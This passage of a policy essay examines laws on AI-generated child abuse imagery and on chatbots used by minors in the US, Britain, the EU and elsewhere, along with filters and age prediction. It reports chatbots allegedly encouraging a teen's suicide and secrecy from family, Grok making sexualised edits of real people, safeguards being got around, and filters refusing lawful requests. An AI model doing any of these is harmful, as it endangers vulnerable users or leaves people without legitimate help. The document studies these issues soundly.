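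The 40 percent rise is measured from a low year. The IWF's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports a total of 8,029 AI images and videos in 2025, up 14 percent. Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, so still images must have fallen by about a third. Even so, analysts found nearly as many images in the first six months of 2026 as in all of 2024.

These figures cover what analysts saw and judged illegal under British law. One child may appear in hundreds of pictures, and the IWF cannot see what people make and keep on their own computers. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) says analysts can often tell that a picture is artificial only because they know the victim and know the scene never happened. Analysts therefore probably count some AI images as non-AI images.

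The American figures are easier to misread. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 1.5 million reports with some link to generative AI, up from 67,000 the year before. More than 1.1 million of them came from Amazon, which had searched data for training AI models, and these contained nothing that could lead police to an offender or a victim. NCMEC now gives the year's total as more than 400,000. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks most of these down by type. About 145,000 concern people who used AI to alter or otherwise work with an existing abuse file, 30,000 concern attempts to generate images, and only 7,000 concern users who had generated or possessed AI abuse images. Quoting the 1.5 million as a count of fake pictures repeats Senator Grassley's mistake of 1995.

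AI-generated abuse images harm real people. NCMEC knows of more than 275 identified children whom offenders depicted in AI abuse images in 2024 and 2025, and many of the offenders were people in the child's life. In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports about sexual images of themselves that they believed to be fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that some of the images may have been made with ordinary editing software. The IWF describes a woman it calls Olivia, whose abuser photographed her between the ages of three and eight. She is now in her twenties, and strangers share free add-on files that make an image model produce new abuse pictures of her.

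The evidence of harm is weaker for pictures that show no real child. The IWF argues that they encourage people to abuse children, and cites a Finnish charity's survey of users of abuse material in which 37 percent said they had sought contact with a child after viewing it. The survey had no comparison group, and people who seek out such material may already have been more dangerous. But there is no good evidence for the opposite theory either, that artificial images could serve as a harmless substitute.

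### The Grok scandal

In late December 2025, users of the social network X found that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would edit photographs to undress strangers. If someone replied to a woman's photograph and asked for her in a transparent bikini, Grok would post the result publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. "Sexualised" included people in swimwear, so many of these images were probably legal. However, the IWF said it had found criminal images of girls aged 11 to 13 that users of a dark-web forum claimed to have made with Grok.

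X first restricted Grok's image editing to paying customers and then said it would block all edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations in January 2026.

According to the IWF, people who collect abuse images prefer open-source models, which anyone can download and run without supervision. Some of their forums ban members who use online services such as Grok, because the companies might trace them. Stronger filters at xAI can keep a schoolgirl's classmates from using Grok to make sexual deepfakes of her, but they don't affect models that people run on their own computers.

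### What American law prohibits

Congress passed the PROTECT Act in 2003, after the Supreme Court struck down an earlier ban on virtual images. The act already covers much AI material because it bans sexually explicit computer-generated pictures that are "indistinguishable" from those of a real minor. A defendant can avoid conviction by proving that no actual child was used to make the picture, unless it shows an identifiable child. Courts have not settled whether that defence applies when a model learned from photographs of real children.

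Prosecutors can avoid this problem by using another part of the act, which covers obscene pictures of minors, including drawings and cartoons, and does not require the child to exist. In 2024 they used it against Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man accused of making thousands of images with the open model Stable Diffusion. In February 2025 the trial judge dismissed the possession charge because the Supreme Court has protected the possession of obscene material at home since 1969. The government appealed the dismissal. The judge let the charges of producing and sending images continue.

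The PROTECT Act has covered fictional depictions from the start. In 2008 an appeals court upheld a conviction involving obscene Japanese cartoons. The obscenity test has kept this coverage fairly narrow, because prosecutors must show that a work is patently offensive and lacks serious value. A graphic novel about an abused child should therefore be legal.

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish an intimate picture of a real, identifiable person of any age without consent. This includes deepfakes that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a photograph. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Someone who makes a deepfake of an adult but shows it to nobody commits no offence under the act.

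Since May 19, 2026, platforms that host users' posts have also had to remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The duty to find copies encourages platforms to hash-match everything users upload. The Federal Trade Commission enforces both duties.

The criminal offence has an exception for matters of public concern, but the removal duty does not. A person whose post is removed has no statutory right to contest the decision, and the act sets no specific penalty for a false request. American copyright law has both safeguards, and critics already consider it too easy to abuse. A platform risks a fine of more than $50,000 if it wrongly leaves a picture up but is immune from liability if it wrongly deletes one in good faith, so it has almost the same incentives as the website in the classified-advertising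 example.

The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a victims' group that had campaigned for the criminal offence, criticised the removal rules as open to misuse. Trump gave critics an example when he told Congress, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too." A politician could plausibly ask a platform to remove a satirical nude, and a small platform would have little reason to refuse. There seems to be no public count of false requests yet.

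### Britain's bans on tools

Britain already banned AI-generated abuse images, and the Crime and Policing Act 2026 also bans software for making them. It will be a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply anything "made or adapted" for creating abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Parliament passed the act in April 2026, but this offence had not come into force by August.

Except in Scotland, the offence also covers tools for making the kinds of drawings of children that a 2009 law already bans. This is broader than the IWF's original blocking list, which deliberately left drawings out. The act also extends the offence of possessing a "paedophile manual" to include instructions for making AI abuse images.

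The purpose requirement protects ordinary developers. According to the government's factsheet on the Crime and Policing Act 2026, the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is meant for people who optimise models for abuse. The wording mostly supports this, because a general image model can produce illegal pictures without anyone having made it for that purpose.

Section 99 of the same act, in force since June 29, 2026, contains a separate offence on nudify tools. It applies if a reasonable person would consider that somebody made or supplied a tool for creating realistic intimate images of adults. The basic offence does not depend on a lack of consent, but a company can defend itself by proving that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool without consent.

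This test could apply to a general-purpose product. If a company advertised an image editor for holiday photographs but added a "spicy" mode and ignored complaints about it, a jury might well decide that it had supplied a nudify tool. That seems sensible, but a cautious company can't know in advance which steps a court will call reasonable, and banning all nudity is the simplest way to be safe. Such a ban would prevent lawful uses by artists and by adults who want nude pictures of themselves.

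The act's clearest opening to monitoring is a border search power unrelated to AI. Border officers who reasonably suspect that a traveller's phone contains abuse images will be able to demand that its owner unlock it, then scan it for known images in about 15 seconds. According to the factsheet, the scan detects nothing else. But a traveller who refuses without a reasonable excuse can be arrested, and officers can then copy the whole phone, which the factsheet says "may identify other offences". In trials on 44 phones and other devices whose owners had consented, 70 percent yielded useful intelligence, and only a third of that was relevant to child protection.

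### The European rules

A 2011 EU directive requires member states to ban "realistic" sexual images of children, but lets them exempt some artificial pictures that a person makes and keeps privately. Governments and the European Parliament have been negotiating a replacement that would explicitly cover AI images, and perhaps also models designed to make them. In October 2026 the IWF was still urging the EU to act. A separate directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise publishing sexual deepfakes that are likely to cause serious harm.

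After the Grok scandal, EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to add a ban on nudify systems to the AI Act, the union's main law on artificial intelligence. The ban covers systems that make abuse images, and systems that make intimate pictures of identifiable people without their consent. Companies had until December 2, 2026 to comply. The ban also applies to systems that reach the market without reasonable safety measures against such use, so it covers general-purpose image models that lack them.

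| Rule | Must a real person be identifiable? | Does it reach drawings? | Does it reach general-purpose models? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTECT Act | No | Yes, if obscene | No, it punishes users | In force |
| Take It Down Act | Yes | No | No, it covers publishers and platforms | Removal duty since May 2026 |
| British ban on abuse-image tools | No | Yes, except in Scotland | Only if made or adapted for abuse images | Not in force by August |
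| British ban on nudify tools | Yes | No | Possibly | In force since June 2026 |
| EU ban on nudify systems | Yes, except for abuse images | Unclear | Yes, if safeguards are inadequate | Compliance date December 2, 2026 |

### When testing a model is a crime

The law discourages companies from checking their safeguards in the most direct way, which is to prompt a model for abuse images. If the safeguard fails, the tester has made an illegal image. A speaker in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) warned the House of Lords that testers could face prosecution for this.

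Developers can instead test indirectly, without requesting an illegal picture, by checking whether a model can draw both children and naked adults. If it can, it can probably combine the two. Developers cannot learn from this test whether a filter would stop a determined user who tries 500 different wordings. The obvious remedy is to remove one of the two abilities. Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022, and its chief executive said that an open model could not contain both children and pornography. Users complained that the new version was worse at drawing human bodies.

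Britain's solution is to let ministers authorise specific people to run tests, under conditions set by regulations. The first version of the bill covered only abuse-image tools. In November 2025 the government widened it to include extreme pornography, intimate images shared without consent and advice on grooming (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies*). The list of subjects grew quickly, but this expansion gives testers more freedom and does not restrict anyone's speech.

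The British scheme is voluntary, and the IWF complains that companies still have no legal duty to test a model before releasing it. The scheme may also favour large companies and established charities over a university student who finds a flaw in an open model. The United States has no comparable federal exemption. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford University, argued in The New York Times in January 2026 that Congress should create one for companies that test in good faith. Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim have proposed a narrower protection for developers who screen their training data for abuse images.

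### What keeps the bans narrow

Abuse images are illegal for viewers of every age, so a ban on them needs no age checks. Courts applying these laws also decide fairly definite questions, such as whether a picture shows a recognisable person who did not consent. But to enforce a duty to protect children from "harmful" conversations, somebody has to decide which lawful ideas are dangerous, and that decision can change with the government.

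The purpose test in Britain's abuse-image offence is the best safeguard for general software, but it also limits what the offence can achieve. Add-on files are small, easy to share and usable offline, so police will probably miss most of them. Politicians may then try to regulate the general models that the files modify, which is Volokh's enforcement-need mechanism. There is already demand for this. The IWF wants developers to build tools that nobody can use to make abuse images, and in a poll it published, 82 percent of British adults said the government should ensure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design.

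The law firm Clyde & Co reports in *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* that the act lets ministers make regulations to reduce the risks of illegal AI-generated content, so they may not need another act of Parliament to respond. The power appears to be limited to illegal content and crime, which should prevent ministers from using it to target lawful speech directly. They could still use it to require a filter on every image model, and a filter that blocked all nudity would block medical drawings and life studies along with the illegal pictures.

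## Laws on what chatbots may say to minors

Laws on chatbot conversations require companies to judge flattery, friendship and emotional dependence in private exchanges. By July 2026, twelve American states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Two of them, California and New York, adopted much stricter laws that autumn.

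### Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI with a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, brought the lawsuit in which Judge Conway declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Garcia said the bot had drawn her son into romantic and sexual talk. In their last exchange it urged him to "come home" to it, though in earlier messages it had told him not to hurt himself.

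Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. According to his parents' suit against OpenAI, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in their conversations, about six times as often as he did, and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he got around its safeguards. Much of both accounts could be true, since OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken during long conversations. *A Victory for Children*, a California Senate press release about the law named after him, states as fact that he died "after coaching by ChatGPT", although this was an unproven allegation when his parents sued.

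Setzer used a companion app, while Raine used a general assistant. A law limited to companion apps would not have covered Raine's case, which helps explain why legislators wrote broad definitions.

States have also sued. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, and at least eight states sued OpenAI in October. Gioino (2026) reports in *New York just banned AI chatbots from pretending to be human* that Iowa accuses ChatGPT of coaching people to hurt themselves or others, and that Arizona says the chatbot sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents. OpenAI says it has already built protections for children. Character.AI had stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025, before California's first chatbot law took effect.

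### What the surveys and tests measured

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, relied on a survey by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that also helped develop the New York bill, according to the New York State Senate. The survey found that 72 percent of teenagers had used an AI companion, including those who had tried one only once, and that 52 percent used one at least a few times a month. In a Pew Research Center survey, 12 percent of American teenagers, or about two and a half million, said they had got emotional support or advice from chatbots. A survey in JAMA Network Open found that 13 percent of people aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental-health advice. Of those, 93 percent found it helpful, though users may also find bad advice helpful.

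Researchers have also tested how chatbots respond to young people in distress. In one test, also in JAMA Network Open, they presented simulated teenage health emergencies to 25 chatbots. General assistants responded appropriately about four times in five, and companion apps about one time in five. The Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-olds and judged 53 percent of 1,200 ChatGPT answers harmful. But it chose prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, and OpenAI has since replaced the model. Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found that assistants handled single messages fairly well but missed warning signs spread over a long conversation.

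*Companion chatbots* (2026), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites a Stanford study of flattery in which AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 percent more often than people did. A single conversation with a flattering chatbot made participants less willing to repair a quarrel. The participants were adults, so the effect on a 13-year-old is uncertain.

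None of this work measures how often chatbots cause serious harm to minors. Suppose 1,000 teenagers in a country die by suicide in a year and 64 percent of all teenagers use chatbots, which is Pew's figure for America. Even if chatbots had no effect on suicide, about 640 of those who died would have used one. Some of their last conversations would be terrible to read, and a lawyer could build a case on them. But if chatbots did cause 30 extra deaths, those would be very hard to notice among the 640. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That shows how many people in danger talk to ChatGPT, but not whether the conversations helped or harmed them.

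It is premature to call the alarm about chatbots a moral panic by Goode and Ben-Yehuda's criteria. Concern is plain, since 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about flattering and delusional output. There is also some hostility. Alex Bores, a sponsor of the New York law, spoke of "predatory AI algorithms". Consensus is strong in California and New York but weaker in Colorado, where the House passed its bill by 42 votes to 22. It is too early to judge volatility. Nobody can show disproportion yet, because nobody has measured the harm. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), another California analysis, states that the full effects on children "are unknown".

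Legislators acted before anyone knew the size of the problem, and their supporters defend this. Healthier Colorado's *Governor Polis Signs Bill to Protect Users from Harms of Conversational AI* (2026) quotes the group's policy manager as saying that people waited a decade before recognising the damage from social media.

### California's two laws

California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on October 13, 2025, was fairly modest. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses", can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Customer-service bots, some video-game characters and stand-alone voice assistants are exempt. Every operator needs a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm. The law does not require age checks, but an operator that knows a user is a minor must disclose that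 the chatbot is AI, suggest a break every three hours, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Injured users can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The same legislature passed AB 1064, which would have kept minors from using any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour, but Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, reproduced in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, he called the behaviour "abhorrent" but objected that the bill could "effectively ban" the technology for young people. He promised to build on SB 243 instead.

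The result was SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. It keeps the old definition, which depends on what a system can do, so it probably covers some general-purpose assistants as well as companion apps (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). The final text requires "reasonable measures" against 14 kinds of output to children, ranging from encouragement of self-harm to excessive flattery (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). The law doesn't let any official add to the list. A company must either establish each user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone.

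Unless a parent changes the settings, the chatbot may not carry over memories from past conversations or send push notifications, and a child can use it for no more than one hour at a time and two hours a day. Prosecutors can seek $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue only for actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

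In eleven months, California's rules expanded to more kinds of content and to adults, and new crisis duties extended them to monitoring. SB 243 provided the definition and the framework, and its author, Senator Steve Padilla, said it was vital to "build upon" it. But SB 243 probably didn't create the demand for tougher rules, because legislators had already voted for the stricter AB 1064 in 2025.

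Newsom's worry about a ban still applies in a weaker form, because a company that identifies and excludes minors avoids most of the new law, including the risk assessments, parental controls and audits. For a small company with few teenage customers, turning them all away may well be the cheapest option. The law also seems to leave a gap, since it repeals SB 243's special rules for minors on January 1, 2027, but most of their replacements don't start until July 1.

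### New York's twelve features

New York already required companion apps to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to interrupt long sessions with reminders, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*. The new law, S9051-B, which Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, applies to far more systems. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". The system need not seem human or be able to sustain a relationship, so nearly every general chatbot qualifies. The law exempts systems for customer service, systems for a business's internal use, and productivity, research or technical tools that cannot talk about anything else.

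The table sets the twelve "unsafe" features beside the nearest rule in Adam's Law.

| Feature barred in New York | Nearest rule in Adam's Law |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that it is a human or living character, or has emotions | No claims to be human, conscious or capable of emotion |
| Implying a personal, professional or authority relationship with the user | No romantic interest and no claim to a special bond |
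| Personal opinions or emotional appeals | None |
| Flattery or sycophancy | No excessive praise out of proportion to the context |
| Unprompted questions or content about the user's emotions | None |
| Using health or personal details from an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago | Memory off unless a parent turns it on |
| Deceiving minors about its mechanical nature | No claims to be human, conscious or capable of emotion |
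| Other features that the attorney general adds | None |
| Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse | No encouragement of these |
| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional help | No discouraging a child from talking to adults, and no help in hiding use |
| Putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails | No discouraging breaks or urging the child to return |
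| Sexually explicit conduct or abuse images | No obscene matter or abuse material |

Adam's Law also covers conduct that isn't on New York's list, such as a chatbot trying to diagnose an illness or asking for purchases to keep a relationship going.

New York's attorney general can add to the list by regulation, without another vote. The power is limited to features that simulate companionship or deceive minors, so the attorney general could not use it to ban a political topic. But "simulates companionship" could describe a friendly tone or a joke.

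New York's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. If one careless failure affected 1,000 children, California prosecutors could seek $5 million. If it affected 1,000 users of any age, New York could seek $25 million, provided a court counted each user as a violation.

### Colorado's narrower duties

Colorado's law covers AI systems open to the public that "primarily" simulate human conversation, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as New York's. The law firm Seyfarth reads it as aimed at general-purpose services. Operators must estimate users' ages by commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods, but the rules for minors apply only to users they know to be minors. For those users, operators must take technically feasible measures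 against sexual content and statements that simulate emotional dependence, and may not offer points or rewards to keep them talking.

Amendments narrowed the bill. An earlier version exempted only "narrowly tailored" educational tools. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* removed those two words and also exempted features inside other software if they were not designed for emotional companionship. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, still found the exemptions unclear and asked the state to explain what counts as a "narrow and discrete topic" (FPF, 2026).

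The penalty changed several times. The House's April text (Colorado General Assembly, *Concerning Requirements for an Operator of a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service*, 2026) set it at $5,000 for each unlawful output. Healthier Colorado puts the final figure at $20,000 per violation. The attorney general may write rules to carry out the law and filed a draft in August 2026, but has no express power to forbid additional outputs.

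Unlike the other two states, Colorado also expressly preserves access to information under a section of the state constitution that protects abortion and under the state's reproductive health statute. A company therefore could not plausibly cite the chatbot law as its reason for blocking a 16-year-old's question about contraception.

### The clauses in dispute

Hochul said that minors would no longer have chatbots that "pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends". That clause is easy to defend after Setzer's death, but New York's wording also covers any "fictional individual or character that is human" and any professional or authority role. A language app whose chatbot plays a waiter in Lyon could violate it, as could a history lesson in which pupils interview a Roman soldier. In *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026), the Business Council objected in May that an earlier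 draft would cover educational and research tools and effectively ban minors from them. California mainly targets claims about the chatbot itself and romantic talk, so ordinary role-play should still be allowed there.

Flattery is harder to define. California forbids praise that is excessive for the context, so a chatbot could still congratulate a child for understanding fractions. New York sets no such threshold. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The ban on personal opinions has the same problem. It would stop a chatbot from telling a teenager that it loves her, but it might also stop it from saying which of her two essays is better.

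New York's memory rule, meant to protect minors, could keep a chatbot from noticing that one is in danger. Hochul said chatbots would no longer be allowed to keep sensitive information about a minor's health. The text restricts using that information after 12 hours or in any later session, with no exception for safety. If a boy writes on Monday that he wants to die and on Wednesday asks for help with a goodbye letter, the chatbot might not connect the two messages. Adam's Law avoids this problem by excluding information needed for a child's safety from its definition of memory.

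Adam's Law bars a chatbot from attempting to "diagnose or treat" a child unless it is a regulated medical device. Legislators had good reason to fear unqualified chatbots offering therapy at any hour. But a girl who asks whether her rash looks like ringworm may only be told to see a doctor, and some families cannot easily afford one. Colorado instead forbids chatbots to present themselves as licensed professionals, which lets them answer her question.

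Software has to examine children's messages to detect a crisis. When a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, Adam's Law requires it either to alert a linked parent or to connect the child with a crisis line. It need not alert a parent if doing so could seriously endanger the child. The July version was much broader. It required an alert whenever an account showed a substantial risk of any harm the bill covered, which might have revealed a gay teenager's questions to hostile parents. The final law still makes companies keep records of self-harm conversations for at least three years after such an alert. Some of a child's most private messages therefore stay on a server, though parents would want those records in a wrongful-death case.

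Business groups objected mostly to the cost. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) opposed the bill unless it was amended, and a startup group called the burden disproportionate. The final text requires independent audits from 2029, or from 2032 for companies with revenue under $500 million. The Children's Advocacy Institute also opposed the bill, but because it wanted a stronger one.

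### An adult who declines an age check

Most state laws treat a chatbot user as an adult unless the company has reason to think otherwise, as the law firm Fox Rothschild notes. New York's law lets a company provide the twelve features only after it has determined that the user is not a minor. A 45-year-old woman in Buffalo who uses a general-purpose chatbot in her browser and refuses to prove her age cannot get these features by typing in her birth date, because the company may accept users' own word only when they say they are minors. The company must offer at least one way to establish age that either needs no government document or keeps the user anonymous to the company.

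If she declines every method, she loses all twelve features. The chatbot can still explain a tax form or fix a spreadsheet, but it isn't allowed to tell her which of two poems it prefers, play a detective in her story, write a graphic sex scene, or take account of the diabetes she mentioned yesterday. Losing the features that promote self-harm or secrecy does her little harm. But the others include much of what makes a chatbot useful to a novelist or a patient, and all of it is lawful for adults.

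In Los Angeles, what happens depends on how she connects and which option the company has chosen. If she uses a phone app, the operating system sends the company the age bracket she gave when setting up the phone, and she gets the adult version without a new check. In a browser, the company needs better evidence of her age, and California's proposed regulations reject a user's own declaration. The law does not specify what happens if she refuses to provide it, but a cautious company would probably treat her as a child or turn her away.

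A company can avoid age checks by giving every user the protections meant for children. An adult on such a service loses push notifications and the chatbot's memory between conversations, and has to stop after an hour at a stretch or two hours in a day. She could lift these restrictions by satisfying the company that she is an adult. The limits on output have no such exception. Read literally, they apply even to an adult who has shown a passport, so nobody on the service could have a romantic role-play or ask for a diagnosis. Users could still have a detective character, the chatbot's opinion of their poems, and a sex scene that is not legally obscene.

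Colorado's law would burden her the least. The company must estimate her age, but it restricts her only if it concludes she is a minor.

### Bills in Congress

The House of Representatives passed the KIDS Act, a package of online child-safety measures, by 267 votes to 117 on June 29, 2026. Its chatbot rules grew out of the SAFE Bots Act, a bill that would require chatbots to tell minors that they are AI, suggest breaks after three hours and offer crisis contacts. SB 243 imposes similar duties. The original bill would also have overridden state laws on the same matters, so a mild federal rule could have replaced stricter ones in California and New York.

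A harsher Senate bill, the GUARD Act, would ban companion chatbots for minors altogether. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025. As introduced, it would also freeze existing chatbot accounts until their owners proved their age, and fine companies up to $100,000 if their bots solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide. Adults who declined an age check would lose access to the whole chatbot, which is more than they would lose in New York. A rival Senate bill, the CHAT Act, would let minors use companion chatbots with a parent's consent. None of these bills had become law when New York acted in late October, and any that Congress has not passed will lapse when its term ends on January 3, 2027.

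### Britain, Australia and China

Britain relies mainly on its general internet law. Ofcom explained in November 2024 that the Online Safety Act covers services where users share bots they have made and chatbots that search the web. A bot that only talks privately with one person could fall outside it. The ministers' new power over illegal AI-generated content could cover a chatbot that encourages suicide, which is a crime in Britain, but is unlikely to cover a chatbot that flatters a child.

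Since March 2026, Australia's industry codes have required age checks before a companion chatbot can produce sexual content or material that promotes suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. The maximum penalty is A$49.5 million. The online safety regulator, Julie Inman Grant, justified the rules partly by citing reports from schools that ten- and eleven-year-olds were spending hours a day with companion chatbots. The checks cover only these few subjects, so an adult who declines one can still use the chatbot for everything else.

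China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. They would require a guardian's consent before a service offers emotional companionship to a minor, a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and a human who takes over when a user threatens suicide. A service that suspected a user was a minor would have to switch to a restricted mode and let the user appeal. Much of this resembles California law, but the draft also forbids chatbots to endanger national security, damage the country's honour or spread rumours. A company that monitored conversations for signs of distress would therefore also have to monitor them for political speech.

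## How language-model filters work and what lawful requests they refuse

To comply with a chatbot law, a company has to make its model withhold some answers from at least some users. Companies were doing this long before laws required it, using output filters, meaning any training or software meant to stop a model from producing certain content. These filters let some harmful answers through and also cause over-refusal, in which a model refuses a lawful and harmless request.

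### Where a filter can stop an answer

A 15-year-old girl can lawfully ask a chatbot what to do about a missed contraceptive pill, and a 40-year-old novelist can lawfully ask it for a scene in which one soldier stabs another to death.

Developers start filtering before they train a language model. They collect an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and discard pages they don't want the model to learn from. One common filter removes any text that contains a word from a list of sexual words, whatever the context. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that such lists remove writing by sex educators and gay people along with the pornography. The girl probably loses little at this stage, because so many pages discuss contraception that the model will learn about it anyway. The novelist loses even less, since a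 list of sexual words doesn't filter out descriptions of stabbings.

Developers then train the model to refuse dangerous requests by showing it examples or by rewarding the answers that raters prefer. This training can also make the model refuse harmless requests with similar wording, such as how to "kill" a frozen computer program. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this can happen even when developers have labelled every training example correctly, and that existing remedies do little to explain why.

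Companies also write rules in ordinary language. They use some in training and put others in hidden instructions before each conversation, where the maker of a homework app, for example, can add its own. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public rulebook since revised, banned only sexual content involving minors in all circumstances, and still allowed non-graphic sex education. It permitted erotica and extreme gore only where the context made them appropriate, as in art, science or news. In one example, a user asks bluntly what happens during intercourse, and the correct response is an anatomical answer, so the girl should get her advice. The novelist should get the scene too, but this is less certain, because in another example a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex and gets a tamer one, even though a story would seem to count as art.

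Finally, separate classifiers can check the request before the model answers it, and the answer before the user sees it. A developer writes a policy, for instance on graphic violence, and the classifier checks whether a text breaks it. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made policies and warns that unclear ones can cause "overly broad filtering". A classifier that receives only a novel's stabbing scene, without the 200 pages before it, may stop the scene halfway through. And when few requests are harmful, most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks are lawful, as with an accurate web filter.

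Each extra check adds its own mistakes. If the model's training, a classifier on requests and a classifier on answers each wrongly block 1 percent of lawful requests, and their errors are independent, about 3 percent of lawful requests fail. At that rate, a novelist who makes 50 requests while writing a book has a 78 percent chance of at least one refusal. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) tested added defences on 1,000 ordinary questions and 200 harmless ones that contained alarming words. Results varied widely between models, but defences that followed a fixed rule, such as rejecting any request whose wording is statistically unusual, were the most prone to refusing harmless requests.

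### Suspected minors

A user's apparent age can change the answer. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for 13- to 17-year-olds to its rulebook. The first, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), is to prioritise teenagers' safety "even when it may conflict with other goals". The model takes extra care over self-harm, sexual role-play, explicit material, dangerous activities, drugs, eating disorders and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. Contraception is not on the list, so the girl should still get her answer unless the model mistakes sex education for explicit material.

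Since January 2026 OpenAI has also used software to estimate which ChatGPT accounts belong to minors. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the estimate is based on how old the account is, when its owner is usually active, how they use it and what age they gave. When the company is unsure, it applies the teenage settings, which reduce graphic violence, sexual or violent role-play and depictions of self-harm. An adult novelist with a new account might therefore get a less violent scene than they asked for, without knowing why. Adults can check in their settings whether the restrictions apply, and can remove them by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-verification company. OpenAI's announcement gives no error rate, so outsiders cannot tell how many adults have to do this.

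Age prediction can also loosen the rules for adults. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT*, OpenAI introduced it after promising to give adults some material it had previously restricted for everyone. A company that cannot tell users' ages has a reason to treat them all as children. Estimating ages may therefore reduce over-refusal for most adults but increase it for those the software mistakes for minors.

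In August 2026 OpenAI turned the teenage settings into a separate version of ChatGPT, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The chatbot should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Governor Newsom signed Adam's Law, which contains similar bans, about three weeks later. Anthropic has taken the simpler approach of requiring users of its Claude app to be at least 18 since the app launched in 2023. In December 2025 it described how it detects users who seem younger.

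These protections require companies to monitor conversations. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set quiet hours and receive alerts. In January the alerts covered signs of acute distress, and in August OpenAI added eating disorders, while limiting how much of the conversation it shares with parents. The August release also included software that detects when a teenager seems to be avoiding homework and steers them towards a study mode. This software examines children's messages for a purpose unrelated to their safety, though many parents will welcome it.

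OpenAI monitors adults as well. In August 2025 it disclosed that staff review conversations its systems have flagged for planned violence against others, and may report an imminent threat to the police. At the time it did not refer cases of self-harm, citing users' privacy. The next month its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would try to contact the parents of a suicidal user under 18, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent. OpenAI adopted both policies before California passed its first chatbot law.

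TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) cautioned that age prediction and the automatic protections still have limits. Age prediction can wrongly restrict an adult novelist, and a 14-year-old whose account looks like an adult's does not get the stricter version.

### Has over-refusal fallen?

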